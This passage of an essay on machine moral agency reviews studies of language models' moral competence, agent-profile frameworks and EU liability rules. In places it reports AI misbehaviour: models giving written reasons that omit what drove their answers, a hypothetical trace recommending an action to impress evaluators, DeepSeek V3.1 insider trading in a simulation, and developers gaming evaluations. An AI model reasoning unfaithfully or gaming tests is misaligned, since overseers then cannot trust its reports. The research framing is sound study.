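Hakli and Mäkelä would still exclude the robot, because unpredictable learning doesn't remove the goal its makers started it with. But babies also start with goals, such as getting food and avoiding pain. They didn't choose these goals, few adults could give them up, and much of what people later want builds on them. One possible reply is that people got these goals from evolution, which is not an agent. Hakli and Mäkelä can't give this reply, because they accept Mele's view that compulsion doesn't have to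 come from an agent. Gudmunsen can, but would then also have to accept that the electrical field would leave Beth autonomous.

A more promising difference is that children develop the ability to question their values while other people are still teaching them. A teenager can argue with her parents about honesty and change her mind, or theirs. The care home's trained network never had this opportunity, but a future robot might go through years of correction and argument while becoming more able to reject what people told it. So the comparison with upbringing supports a history condition that rules out only some ways of making machines.

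### What training records could settle

Although their histories differ, all three care-home robots fail Hakli and Mäkelä's test, because their makers supplied the table, the duties or the training target. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* rejects the idea that a robot that is not a moral agent could still be partially responsible as a member of a group of people and machines, so these robots would not be partially responsible either.

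For a more sophisticated machine, an assessor would have to investigate its past, and examining the machine might not be enough. Suppose a robot develops its values through years of argument, and an engineer then copies its software into a second robot with the same body. The patient's daughter would see no difference between them, and neither would a developer who compared every number in their files. Similarly, a complete scan of Ann's and Beth's brains might not reveal which of them the brainwashers had visited, though the dean's payments to the brainwashers would.

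The assessor would therefore need evidence from outside the machine, such as the training data, the targets its developers set, the versions they saved during development, and a log of who changed what. These records could be incomplete or false, but they could also be far more detailed than anything we have about a person's childhood. What she should look for depends on the theory. On Fischer's view, she would need to know whether anyone had overridden the machine's way of reasoning. On Herdova's, she would need to know what its makers wanted it for, while on Frankfurt's she could ignore the records.

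Even perfect records would not settle how to classify the copied robot. If classification depends on how its values first developed, the copy shares the original's history, and a factory could quickly produce a thousand responsible robots by copying one. If it depends on how this particular robot acquired its values, an engineer installed them, much as the brainwashers installed Beth's.

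## Can the process behind a language model's moral answers be checked?

Training records might show how a language model got its weights, but they would not show how it reaches a particular answer. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant whether to call a doctor about a confused patient who has refused a heart drug. The assistant recommends calling and says that the danger to the patient outweighs his wishes. Anyone who classifies machines by process needs to know whether that danger influenced the recommendation.

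An investigator could read the assistant's written reasoning, change the case and see whether the answer changes, or measure what happens inside the model. All three methods concern computation, so they would not show whether the assistant feels anything or whether its values have the right history.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguish between testing a model's *moral performance*, which is whether it produces morally appropriate outputs, and testing its *moral competence*, which is whether it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" for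 the use of that knowledge in concrete situations.

Chomsky's distinction helps explain why a competent speaker sometimes makes grammatical mistakes. With language models, people usually worry about the reverse, that a model performs well without being competent. Haas and colleagues call this the *facsimile problem*. A model may reproduce the patterns of moral reasoning in its training data without reasoning morally itself. The care-home robot with stored answers is an extreme facsimile. If a language model were a facsimile, it would have to be a subtler one that recombines familiar moral arguments.

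Haas and colleagues describe two further difficulties. Moral decisions depend on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral, and when a model is used all over the world, its users hold different moral views.

The paper's reasons for valuing competence are partly practical. An article from UAB, the university of one of the paper's co-authors, gives the example of a model that decides how to allocate organ transplants. It quotes the paper's claim that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". This claim treats competence as evidence of what a model will do in untested cases, so it addresses the coverage gap. Someone worried about the process gap would care about competence even if it made no difference to the model's future answers.

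Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory tests to tell competence from imitation. An adversarial test tries to make an imitation fail. For example, a tester might describe a confused patient who refuses a heart drug because it is meant for the man in the next bed. A model that had only learned that confused patients should take their heart drugs might advise a nurse to persuade the patient to take it. A confirmatory test looks for signs of competence, such as a recommendation that becomes more urgent as the danger increases.

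These examples test a model's outputs, but the definition of competence concerns how the model produces them. Moor's tests for explicit ethical agents had the same weakness. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* also observes that recent benchmarks are based on different definitions of moral competence and so lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the verdict

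Many tests have only compared a model's verdicts with people's, which is a poor way to detect competence. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, also criticise existing evaluations for focusing on whether models match human judgments.

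Many newer models write out a "thinking trace" before they give a final answer, which makes another approach possible. In *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu, Lee and colleagues scored these traces. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for judging reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential. Another language model then judged which criteria each trace met.

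Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas. On average, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for weighing, which does not match its results for individual models.) Success in mathematics, programming and general reasoning did not predict success on the moral dilemmas.

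A low score might mean that a model reasoned badly, or that it wrote down little of its reasoning. In several model families, a smaller model scored higher than the largest one. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models may need to spell out steps that larger ones can do implicitly. If so, the score partly measures how much a model has to write. For models such as GPT-5, the judge usually saw only a summary of the trace, because the company did not release the original.

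In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examine *MoReBench* and dispute its pessimistic conclusion. They think the models know more than an open-ended answer shows, and that many of the experts' criteria are too specific. Lazar also co-wrote *Discerning What Matters* and *Beyond Verdicts*, which are both more sceptical about existing tests, so the disagreement doesn't divide researchers into two fixed camps.

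In their first experiment, they asked models to write criteria for a dilemma, as the experts had. For 100 of the dilemmas, lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro included 84% to 89% of the considerations in the human lists, again according to a language-model judge. The same models' open-ended answers to those dilemmas had scored only 68% to 72%.

Zhu and Lazar also checked the experts' criteria against *MoReBench*'s own rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. They used GPT-5.4 to identify the criteria that broke this rule, 44% of the total, and to propose more general versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. When Zhu and Lazar rescored 13 models using the revised criteria, the average score rose from 71% to 89%.

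The first experiment is good evidence that models can list the considerations that matter in a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they can reason with them. Lists by four much smaller models included 81% to 86% of the human considerations, although their open-ended answers scored only 54% to 58%. A small model could list general points, such as considering everyone affected and respecting people's choices, without being able to apply them to a difficult case. Comparing each model's list with the experts' list for a different dilemma would help, because if the overlap were still high, much of it would consist of such general points.

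The rescoring supports the narrower conclusion that the original scores depended heavily on how the experts worded their criteria. Replacing demanding criteria with more general ones usually raises scores, even if the demanding ones were fair. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models make judgments for the right sort of reasons.

### Can the model defend its answer?

A model that only imitates moral reasoning might produce a convincing argument but fail when someone questions it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested this on nine models with 200 ambiguous dilemmas. After a model gave its verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the kind of argument the model had used and wrote the critical questions for that kind of argument. For example, someone who argues from consequences should be able to say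 how likely those consequences are.

The model then answered the questions, and two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored its answers on whether the claims were reasonable and relevant, and whether together they gave enough support to the conclusion. In 90% of cases, the judges agreed about whether a defence had failed on at least one point, and people resolved the rest.

About 18% of the scored defences failed. Failure rates ranged from 1% for GPT-5.4 to 51% for Llama 3.3 and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models failed more often by qualifying their claims under questioning than by contradicting themselves or abandoning their original argument, both of which were rare. As Henselmans and colleagues recognise, a reasonable person might also qualify their claims under questioning, so a lower failure rate does not necessarily mean greater moral competence.

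Henselmans and colleagues conclude that, for these dilemmas, the results rule out a strong form of the facsimile hypothesis, according to which a model that only matches surface patterns would fail under such questions. The results do count against very shallow imitation, but human writing contains many defences of moral arguments as well as the arguments themselves, so a model that learned to imitate the arguments could also have learned to imitate the defences. The answers also come after the verdict, so they show that a model can give good reasons for its recommendation, but not that those reasons led to it.

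The study's other comparison reveals more about process. For the eight models where this was possible, Henselmans and colleagues applied the same procedure to the reasoning each model wrote before its verdict and the justification it gave afterwards. Claude classified the two as different kinds of argument in 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. The justifications appealed to consequences about twice as often as the earlier reasoning did.

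Some of these differences may be inconsistencies in Claude's classifications, since no second judge checked them. But an assessor who read only the final answers could easily conclude that a model relies mainly on consequences when its earlier reasoning relied more on values. The reasoning was also slightly easier to defend than the justification, but the model could see both when defending the reasoning, and only the justification when defending the justification.

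Henselmans and colleagues could not include GPT-5.4 in this comparison because OpenAI returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they had only the companies' summaries of the reasoning, which they note can misrepresent the original. An employee with access to the full reasoning might therefore be able to make a comparison that outsiders cannot.

### Do the stated reasons match the choice?

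In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for a mismatch between what models say and what they choose. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. They asked for answers in three ways: directly, with step-by-step reasoning, and in the role of a moral philosopher. Language models then sorted more than 600 answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

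The judges placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for human adults. The proportion was high even for small models and did not change significantly with the way the researchers asked. Overall, the models' reasoning and choices were strongly associated. But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often combined high-stage arguments with choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of lower stages. They call this *moral decoupling*. Their hypothesis, which they call "moral ventriloquism", is that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally comes with it.

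The mismatch would be important evidence if it were reliable, because a model that argued for one choice and made another would probably not be choosing for the reasons it gave. However, Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give, not the choices they make. Someone could refuse to steal the drug because he was afraid of prison, or because he believed respect for property was a universal duty, so a choice by itself probably does not belong to any stage. A better test would have independent assessors judge which option a model's argument supports, without knowing which one it chose.

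The comparison with human adults is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model could have learned moral principles without passing through the stages that children do. A test of present reasoning should not require humanlike development. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that Kohlberg's top stages closely resemble what companies train models to say, and that behaviour alone cannot establish their hypothesis. They did not check the judges' classifications against human ones.

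### What a written reason can show

A model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues influenced models' answers, for instance by making "(A)" the correct option in every example question. The models often followed the pattern but gave other reasons for their answers. Kasat and colleagues cite later work that found similar omissions in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models that write out their reasoning before answering.

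A thinking trace still has some value. A model generates each piece of text partly from the text it has already produced, so a trace can be part of the computation as well as a report on it. If a model needs to write down several steps of a sum to get the right answer, those steps probably help produce it.

Researchers can test this by editing the trace. They could delete or reverse the sentence about the danger to the patient, then let the assistant finish. If it still recommended calling a doctor, that sentence was probably unnecessary, although the model might have worked out the danger again from the description of the case. Tamera Lanham and colleagues used similar interventions in 2023 and found that, on most of the tasks they studied, more capable models depended less on what they had written. Moral questions may be especially hard to investigate this way, because a model can often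 reach a verdict without writing anything first.

A model's stated reasons are more useful when they are incriminating. If an assistant writes in its trace that it will recommend a call because this will impress its evaluators, that is a reason to investigate. The trace is much less informative if the assistant writes only about the patient's welfare, since training may have taught it to do so whatever produced the recommendation.

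### Changing the case

Changing one feature of a case at a time and comparing the answers can reveal influences missing from the model's explanations. If a morally irrelevant change alters the answer, something other than the relevant considerations is affecting it. Oh and Demberg's finding about relabelled options is an example. In *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark that pairs fables with their morals, the largest models did well on the basic task, but altered versions showed that they relied on memorised material and on the position of the options.

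Kilov and colleagues tested whether models could find the morally relevant features of a case for themselves. Most published dilemmas make these features obvious by leaving out everything else and using words like "steal" or "lie". A nurse, however, has to notice a patient's shaking hand among irrelevant details, such as the television or his daughter's question about parking.

In the first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people answered 12 published dilemmas. The researchers kept the best human answer to each dilemma, and 590 assessors compared pairs of answers on five tasks: identifying the relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons why they mattered, reaching a conclusion, and noticing what further information would help. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task. Four did significantly better at identifying the relevant features, led by GPT-4o,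 with an estimated win rate of about 58% against the human answers.

The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. Three models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with an estimated chance of about 41% of winning a comparison. The other three did not differ significantly from people on this task, and no model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions.

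The reversal suggests that tidy dilemmas make some models look more competent than they are. But irrelevant detail may not have caused the drop, because the stories in the second experiment were also new, while the models may have seen the published dilemmas during training. The drop could also reflect a change in assessors, since most in the first experiment lived in the United States or Canada and most in the second lived in the United Kingdom. A more direct test would compare two versions of the same new story, one with the extra detail and one without.

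Kilov and colleagues also included answers from professional philosophers in the second experiment, and assessors did not rate these significantly higher than ordinary people's answers. The philosophers may have been no better at these tasks, or the assessors may have been unable to recognise good moral reasoning reliably. The second possibility would also weaken the results about the models. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

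### Consistency as a kind of competence

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, define competence without requiring agreement about which moral views are correct. They propose four conditions that they think any coherent way of making decisions must satisfy. In the table, *p* is the proportion of runs in which a model takes a particular action at a given level of stakes, and *c* is the proportion of clear cases in which it picks the better option.

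| Condition | What it requires | Score, in outline |
|---|---|---|
| Stability (*S*) | Rewording a case does not affect the choice | 1 minus the spread between wordings, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Monotonicity (*M*) | As the stakes rise, *p* stays the same or moves in one direction | Net change in *p* divided by its total movement |
| Decisiveness (*D*) | The model does not choose as if tossing a coin | 1 − 4 × the average of *p*(1 − *p*) |
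| Pareto viability (*P*) | The model picks an option that everyone involved prefers and the relevant authorities permit | 2*c* − 1 |

The first two scores are adjusted for chance variation. The overall score is (*S* × *M* × *D* × *P*)^¼, with any negative value of *P* counted as zero. A model that completely fails one condition therefore scores zero overall, however well it does on the others.

Suppose *p* is 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 at five increasing levels of danger. The net change is 0.6, but the total movement is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8, so *M* is 0.75 before the adjustment. If *p* had risen steadily from 0.2 to 0.8, *M* would be 1.

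Libert and colleagues tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, a monitoring system detects a chemical leak. Its instructions forbid it to intervene without a manager's approval, but an engineer asks it to act immediately. In another, the model must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a user of a financial service wants a direct answer about its data policies, but the company would rather send her a link. Each ambiguous case came in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and each model faced every combination 100 times. Further runs added information that made one option clearly better.

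No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Rewording a case without changing any morally relevant fact shifted how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the shift was more than 50 points in at least one job. Doing well in one job did not predict doing well in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 in the chemical leak case but 0.21 in the financial service.

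These large effects are a good reason not to infer a model's moral views from one version of a dilemma. But three scripted situations are too few to show how models behave in general. People's moral judgments also change with the wording of a question, so sensitivity to wording, though a flaw in an agent's reasoning, does not show that the agent isn't reasoning.

A model can also score high and still fail seriously. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.81 in the financial service because it almost always gave the user the details she wanted. It sometimes still gave them after the legal team had warned that the company's documents contained errors and the user had said she would rather read the policy online. Its Pareto viability score was only 0.43, meaning it picked the better option in about 72% of the clear cases.

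The care-home robot with stored answers could get a perfect score on a version of this test. It receives ten features instead of a written description, so rewording cannot affect it. It always gives the same answer to the same case, and its makers could fill in its table of answers to meet the other two conditions. Libert and colleagues say that their kind of competence can be assessed from behaviour alone, so it is useful for deciding whether to rely on a machine, but it differs from competence as Haas and colleagues define it.

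Tests of other formal conditions would have the same limitation. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) concerns transitivity, the requirement that someone who ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above politeness should also rank honesty above politeness. A table of answers could also meet this requirement perfectly.

A failed consistency test gives only imprecise evidence about a model's process. Libert and colleagues describe two explanations that fit their data. The model may have a settled way of deciding, which the wording of a case sometimes disrupts, or it may have no settled way of deciding at all. The difference matters on a process-based account because the first kind of model might be a moral agent that makes mistakes, while the second would have no stable moral reasons.

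### Looking inside the model

To choose between these explanations, researchers may have to measure what happens inside a model while it answers. One method is to train a *probe*, a simple program that takes the numbers a model computes while it reads a case and predicts a fact about the case, such as whether the patient is in danger. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the model's internal numbers contain information about danger. But the model may not use that information, just as the care home's computer might store a patient's age without any robot using it.

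To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. They can disable the part that carries it, which is called *ablation*, or replace the numbers there with those from another case. Suppose the assistant reads two descriptions that differ only in how dangerous it would be to miss the dose. A researcher copies the internal pattern for "harmless" into its processing of the dangerous case. If the assistant stops recommending a call to the doctor, though the text is the same, the pattern that was replaced probably helped to produce the recommendation. The researcher would also have to copy in some unrelated patterns, to check that other changes of the same size don't have the same effect.

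According to Kasat and colleagues, Sebastian Schacht and Carsten Lanquillon used ablation in 2025 to identify groups of artificial neurons that specialise in different dimensions of morality. This result suggests that some moral distinctions correspond to identifiable parts of a model, but it falls far short of explaining a particular verdict. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that interpretability researchers can trace causal links between internal representations in smaller models, but cannot yet confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations.

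Researchers also have to decide what a pattern represents. A pattern that is active whenever a patient is in danger may instead be responding to medical vocabulary or a worried tone. Researchers could test this with cases that separate the possibilities, such as a calm description of a deadly mistake and an alarming description of a harmless one. Some other interpretation might still fit however many cases they tried, which is a smaller version of the coverage gap.

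Despite these difficulties, internal measurements could distinguish the robot with weighted duties from the robot with stored answers, which no test of verdicts can do. If researchers found a part of a language model that represented danger in many kinds of situation, and always counted in favour of protecting the person at risk, they would have evidence that the model's computation was more like weighing considerations than looking up answers.

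### A process, or a more detailed observation?

The methods are more convincing together than separately. Suppose the assistant says it recommended a call because the missed dose was dangerous. When an investigator changes the case so that the missed dose is harmless, the assistant stops recommending a call. When she only rewords the original case or adds irrelevant detail, it still recommends one. A developer then finds an internal pattern for danger and shows that suppressing it also stops the recommendation. It would then be hard to argue that the stated reason had no influence on the recommendation.

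Nobody has yet produced such a combination of evidence for a language model's moral judgments in general. Most of the studies examine what models write or how their choices vary. They can support a finer classification than verdicts alone, for example by separating models that keep the same verdict when the wording changes from models that do not. This classification still relies on observable features, so two models could match on all of them and compute their answers in different ways.

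Even the finer classification may not apply to a model independently of how it is used. Libert and colleagues varied a model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance affects its output, in a simulation where it could engage in insider trading. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in about 5% of runs at the lowest setting and 53% at a higher one, though three other models refused at every setting. An assessor would therefore have to classify the assistant as the care home uses it, including its settings, instructions and tools, because the same model could belong in a different class elsewhere.

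Internal measurements could support a process-based classification if "process" means computation. But a developer with full access can observe the computation, so she could include the internal pattern for danger in her level of abstraction. The nurse and anyone else outside the company would have to rely on the developer's report.

If "process" means mental states, the measurements do not settle the main dispute. Misselhorn could count a pattern that reliably favours protecting patients as something like a desire, and Semler could treat it as evidence that the assistant responds to moral reasons. Véliz could accept every measurement and still argue that the assistant does not value the patient's life, because it feels nothing.

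## Which kind of classification suits which purpose?

A care home can decide whether to let an artificial assistant call nurses even if Véliz and Misselhorn still disagree about whether it is a moral agent. The manager has to test the assistant before relying on it, find out who would have to pay if it harmed a patient, and decide whom to blame. She might also tell a developer what kind of machine to build next. Each of these tasks requires different information.

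### Five points of comparison

The table compares classifications based on outputs and effects with those based on processes. Process-based classifications have separate columns for computation, mental states and history because these three differ on almost every point.

| Question | Outputs and effects | Computation | Mental states | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would assessors agree? | Usually, once they agree what to count | Often about the code, less often about what it represents | Easily about simple machines, hardly at all about sophisticated ones | About the facts if good records exist, less about which facts matter |
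| What access do they need? | Use of the machine, or its log | Code or weights, and a way to interpret them | No agreed method exists | Records of development |
| How could a developer game it? | Train the machine for the test | Add a component that looks ethical but does little | Train the machine to talk as if it had feelings | Edit or withhold the records |
| Does it predict new cases? | Well, if they resemble old ones | Best, if someone understands the mechanism | Partly | Weakly, though it can reveal gaps in training |
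| Does it justify blame? | No, it shows only what the machine caused | Not by itself | Yes, on the standard view | Not by itself, though on some views it can excuse |

Assessors who agree on what counts as a missed alert will nearly always count the same total, but they also have to agree on how many are too many. People who require mental states for moral agency agree easily about simple machines such as the reminder robots. They would find it much harder to agree about a machine that behaved very much like a person, which is the case where people would most want an answer.

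Developers have a reason to game any classification that affects whether they can sell a machine. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. An inspector could have found this by reading the code. But researchers first noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust fumes on ordinary roads, so testing the cars in more realistic conditions also worked.

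Companies could also game process-based classifications. A company could give a robot a file listing duties that hardly affected its verdicts. An assessor could catch this by changing the duties' weights and checking whether the verdicts changed. It would be harder to catch a company that had trained an assistant to write about patients' welfare regardless of the real basis for its recommendations.

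Some mental states help predict behaviour more than others. If a robot has something that works like a desire to protect patients, knowing this helps to predict what it will do. Knowing whether it feels anything may not help at all, since a moral zombie would feel nothing and still behave exactly as a person does. Véliz could therefore be right that moral agency requires feeling, although this condition would be of little use to someone testing a robot.

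### Testing before release

Before a machine is released, an assessor mainly wants to know what it will do where people will use it. With the reminder robots, she can run all 1,024 situations and have the makers correct any mistakes. She doesn't need to know which robot weighs duties and which looks up answers, unless the care home plans to add features later.

A language-model assistant on a hospital ward will face far too many situations to test them all. Whoever decides whether to use it would have to combine tests of its outputs, using the ward's own instructions and tools, with whatever the developer can show them about the mechanism. They don't have to decide whether the assistant is a moral agent, because a machine could be safe to use without being one, and many people who are moral agents should not be in charge of a ward's medicines.

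### Deciding what to build

Designers can often choose the process behind a machine's behaviour instead of having to discover it. Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents can therefore help them describe what they want to build, even though outsiders find it hard to apply. They then have to decide whether the machine needs ethical reasoning.

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins criticise the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents. They distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. For example, the Corti system warns a human that someone on the phone may be having a heart attack. The situation is morally charged, but the human makes the final decision.

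*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) replies to this paper. Its eight contributors write separately and agree on little except that the research is worthwhile. Adam Poulsen thinks care robots should reason ethically, because good care depends on each patient's values. Without such reasoning, a robot might fail to work out that an elderly person needs company. But he would limit it to predetermined situations, and he would not give it to a surgical robot, which could injure a patient by changing its behaviour during an operation. He thinks safe design is enough for surgical robots.

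Other contributors are more cautious. The Andersons do not want machines to be able to act unethically, and they recommend keeping a person involved where people disagree about the ethics. They would blame a machine's designers and builders for its unethical behaviour. Winfield builds ethical robots to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour, but he is sceptical about using them in the real world.

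Poulsen's approach is sensible because it starts from the task, but care and surgery differ less sharply than they seem to. A reminder robot that adapts to its patients could learn to respect a refusal caused by confusion, and the patient could die. The limits on what the robot may decide therefore matter at least as much as its ability to reason.

### Profiles instead of rankings

A label such as "explicit agent" leaves out much of what testers and designers want to know, such as how long a machine can work without help and what it can change. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes giving each system a profile with five dimensions:

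- *Goal-directedness.* At the minimal level, there are states that the system seeks out and maintains when something disturbs them, so attributing goals to it helps to predict its behaviour. At a higher level, it represents how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and uses both to choose an action.
- *Autonomy.* The system can start activity by itself. It is more autonomous if it relies on what it has learned more than on what its designers built in.
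- *Efficacy.* It can affect the world without someone else having to act.
- *Planning.* It can make decisions that depend on one another over a long period. Even minimal planning requires it to have learned that some outcomes are useful as means to others.
- *Intentionality.* It can act for reasons. Dung suggests that having beliefs, and being able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, is enough for this.

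None of these dimensions requires consciousness by definition, though Dung leaves open whether some forms of agency in fact require it. A system must be at least minimally goal-directed to count as an agent. One system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, and often neither system meets this condition.

The next table gives plausible scores for the reminder robot with weighted duties and for a current language-model agent. Suppose the agent manages the care home's medicine supplies, and can read stock records, write to pharmacies and place orders.

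| Dimension | Robot with weighted duties | Language-model agent | Where an assessor could look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal, perhaps higher | Clearly above minimal in behaviour, though the mechanism is uncertain | Behaviour for the minimal level; experiments or the algorithm for the higher one |
| Autonomy | Minimal | Moderate | Mostly behaviour |
| Efficacy | Very little | Low if staff supervise, higher if they don't | Behaviour |
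| Planning | None | Substantial | Long tasks, the algorithm or the training |
| Intentionality | None | Disputed | Behaviour, tests of reflection and internal measurements |

The robot starts its rounds by itself but learns nothing on the ward. Its efficacy is very low because a nurse has to act on its alerts. The agent may need an instruction to begin, but it can then take many steps, notice that a pharmacy has run out of a drug, and try another. Checks on language models have not yet settled whether the agent has beliefs, or whether it really reflects on its reasons or only writes as if it did.

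The robot that uses weighted scoring might reach the higher level of goal-directedness, because its scoring resembles combining what an action will achieve with how much that matters. The robot with stored answers does nothing like this, so the two could have different profiles even though they reach the same verdicts.

Psychologists test for this difference in animals with *outcome devaluation*. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing. If the rat presses less before it can learn that pressing now brings something unpleasant, it was probably acting on the value of the food and not just from habit. A developer could similarly reduce the weight that the robot gives to preventing harm and check whether its verdicts change at once.

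Dung holds that autonomy and efficacy typically show in overt behaviour, with deception as an exception. This seems right about efficacy but only partly right about autonomy. An observer can see whether a machine starts without help, but may not be able to tell whether its flexible behaviour comes from learning or from a very long list of rules that its designers wrote. The higher level of autonomy therefore depends partly on the machine's history.

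### How much can a profile tell a regulator?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) designed the profiles in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* for people who govern AI. Each profile gives a system scores from 0 to 5 for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks a system can do). Their examples include older systems, which are useful here mainly for showing how the method works.

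| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Under Dung's rule for comparing profiles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has more agency than ChatGPT-3.5. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the car, neither has more agency than the other, because the car is more autonomous and efficacious but less general.

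These scores can guide oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for a system that does one automated task, and continuous monitoring with a way to override the system at level 4 of autonomy. People can test a system with simple goals by comparing its outputs with its instructions, but may also need to examine its internal reasoning if its goals are complex. A profile that mentions no mental states can therefore help people decide when to examine a system's internal processes.

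Assigning the scores takes judgment. Efficacy depends on both how much a system can change its environment and whether that environment is simulated, physical, or one it can affect only through people. A machine with limited effects in the physical world and one with complete control of a simulation both score 3, though only the first could crush someone's hand. AlphaGo scores 1 because it cannot alter the rules of Go, but another assessor might treat its mastery of the game as complete control and give it 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the field has no standard measure of autonomy and that their efficacy scores are only initial guidance.

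The two frameworks also use "autonomy" differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could score an unsupervised robot that follows fixed rules fairly high because it needs no direction, while Dung would score it low because its designers supplied everything it knows. Researchers have not settled on a list of dimensions either. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) collects features from 21 works, including "temporal coherence", which concerns memory, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat memory as increasing goal complexity.

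Profiles also go out of date, because new tools, memory or millions of users can change a model's profile while its weights stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing agents regularly for each use.

Neither framework measures moral agency. Dung sets it aside as a specific form of agency that involves acting on moral reasons, which agency in general does not require. An agent that defrauds pensioners would score high on most dimensions if it planned for weeks, adapted to each victim and moved the money itself, even if it never treated a victim's interests as a reason to stop. Even the highest level of intentionality requires only that the agent reflect on its reasons, which need not be moral.

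One could add a sixth dimension for responsiveness to moral reasons, similar to ethical sensitivity in Wallach and Allen's scheme. But an assessor would have to decide whether to score the machine's answers or the processes that produce them. The profile also would not show how high a machine must score before anyone could blame it.

### Czyszczoń's three variables

Czyszczoń's 2025 reassessment of Moor's scheme is also meant for regulators. Czyszczoń thinks the scheme still works for expert systems and rule-based robots, but works less well for systems that learn or generate outputs nobody specified. According to Czyszczoń, no existing classification tracks three variables together: how complex a machine is, how much autonomy people have delegated to it, and how predictable its behaviour is.

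The proposed Responsibility Index, or RI3, combines complexity, autonomy and predictability and links each to duties under the EU's AI Act. Complexity corresponds to risk management, autonomy to human oversight, and predictability to traceability and interpretability. Czyszczoń also treats moral agency as a role that a machine acquires through its relations with developers, users and institutions, rather than as a property of the machine alone. Accountability may therefore shift from a developer to a hospital when the hospital starts using the machine on its wards.

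The relational idea is more persuasive than the index. An assessor could fill in all three variables without learning whether tired nurses accept every recommendation the machine makes, and that may matter more than the machine's complexity in deciding who is accountable. Czyszczoń also accepts that researchers have yet to work out how much autonomy or unpredictability should trigger extra duties.

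One of Czyszczoń's main examples is inaccurate. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise self-driving car, which struck her and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. She survived, but Czyszczoń writes that the Cruise car killed her after failing to recognise her in dim light. The case still shows that several parties can contribute to one injury.

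The index also fits the AI Act less closely than Czyszczoń suggests. The Act's risk classes depend mainly on what people use a system for, so a fairly simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk, while a complex and unpredictable one that writes song lyrics need not be. Czyszczoń expected the Act to apply fully in 2026, but according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

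### Who pays when a machine causes harm?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which entered into force in December 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it will cover products that companies put on the market after that date.

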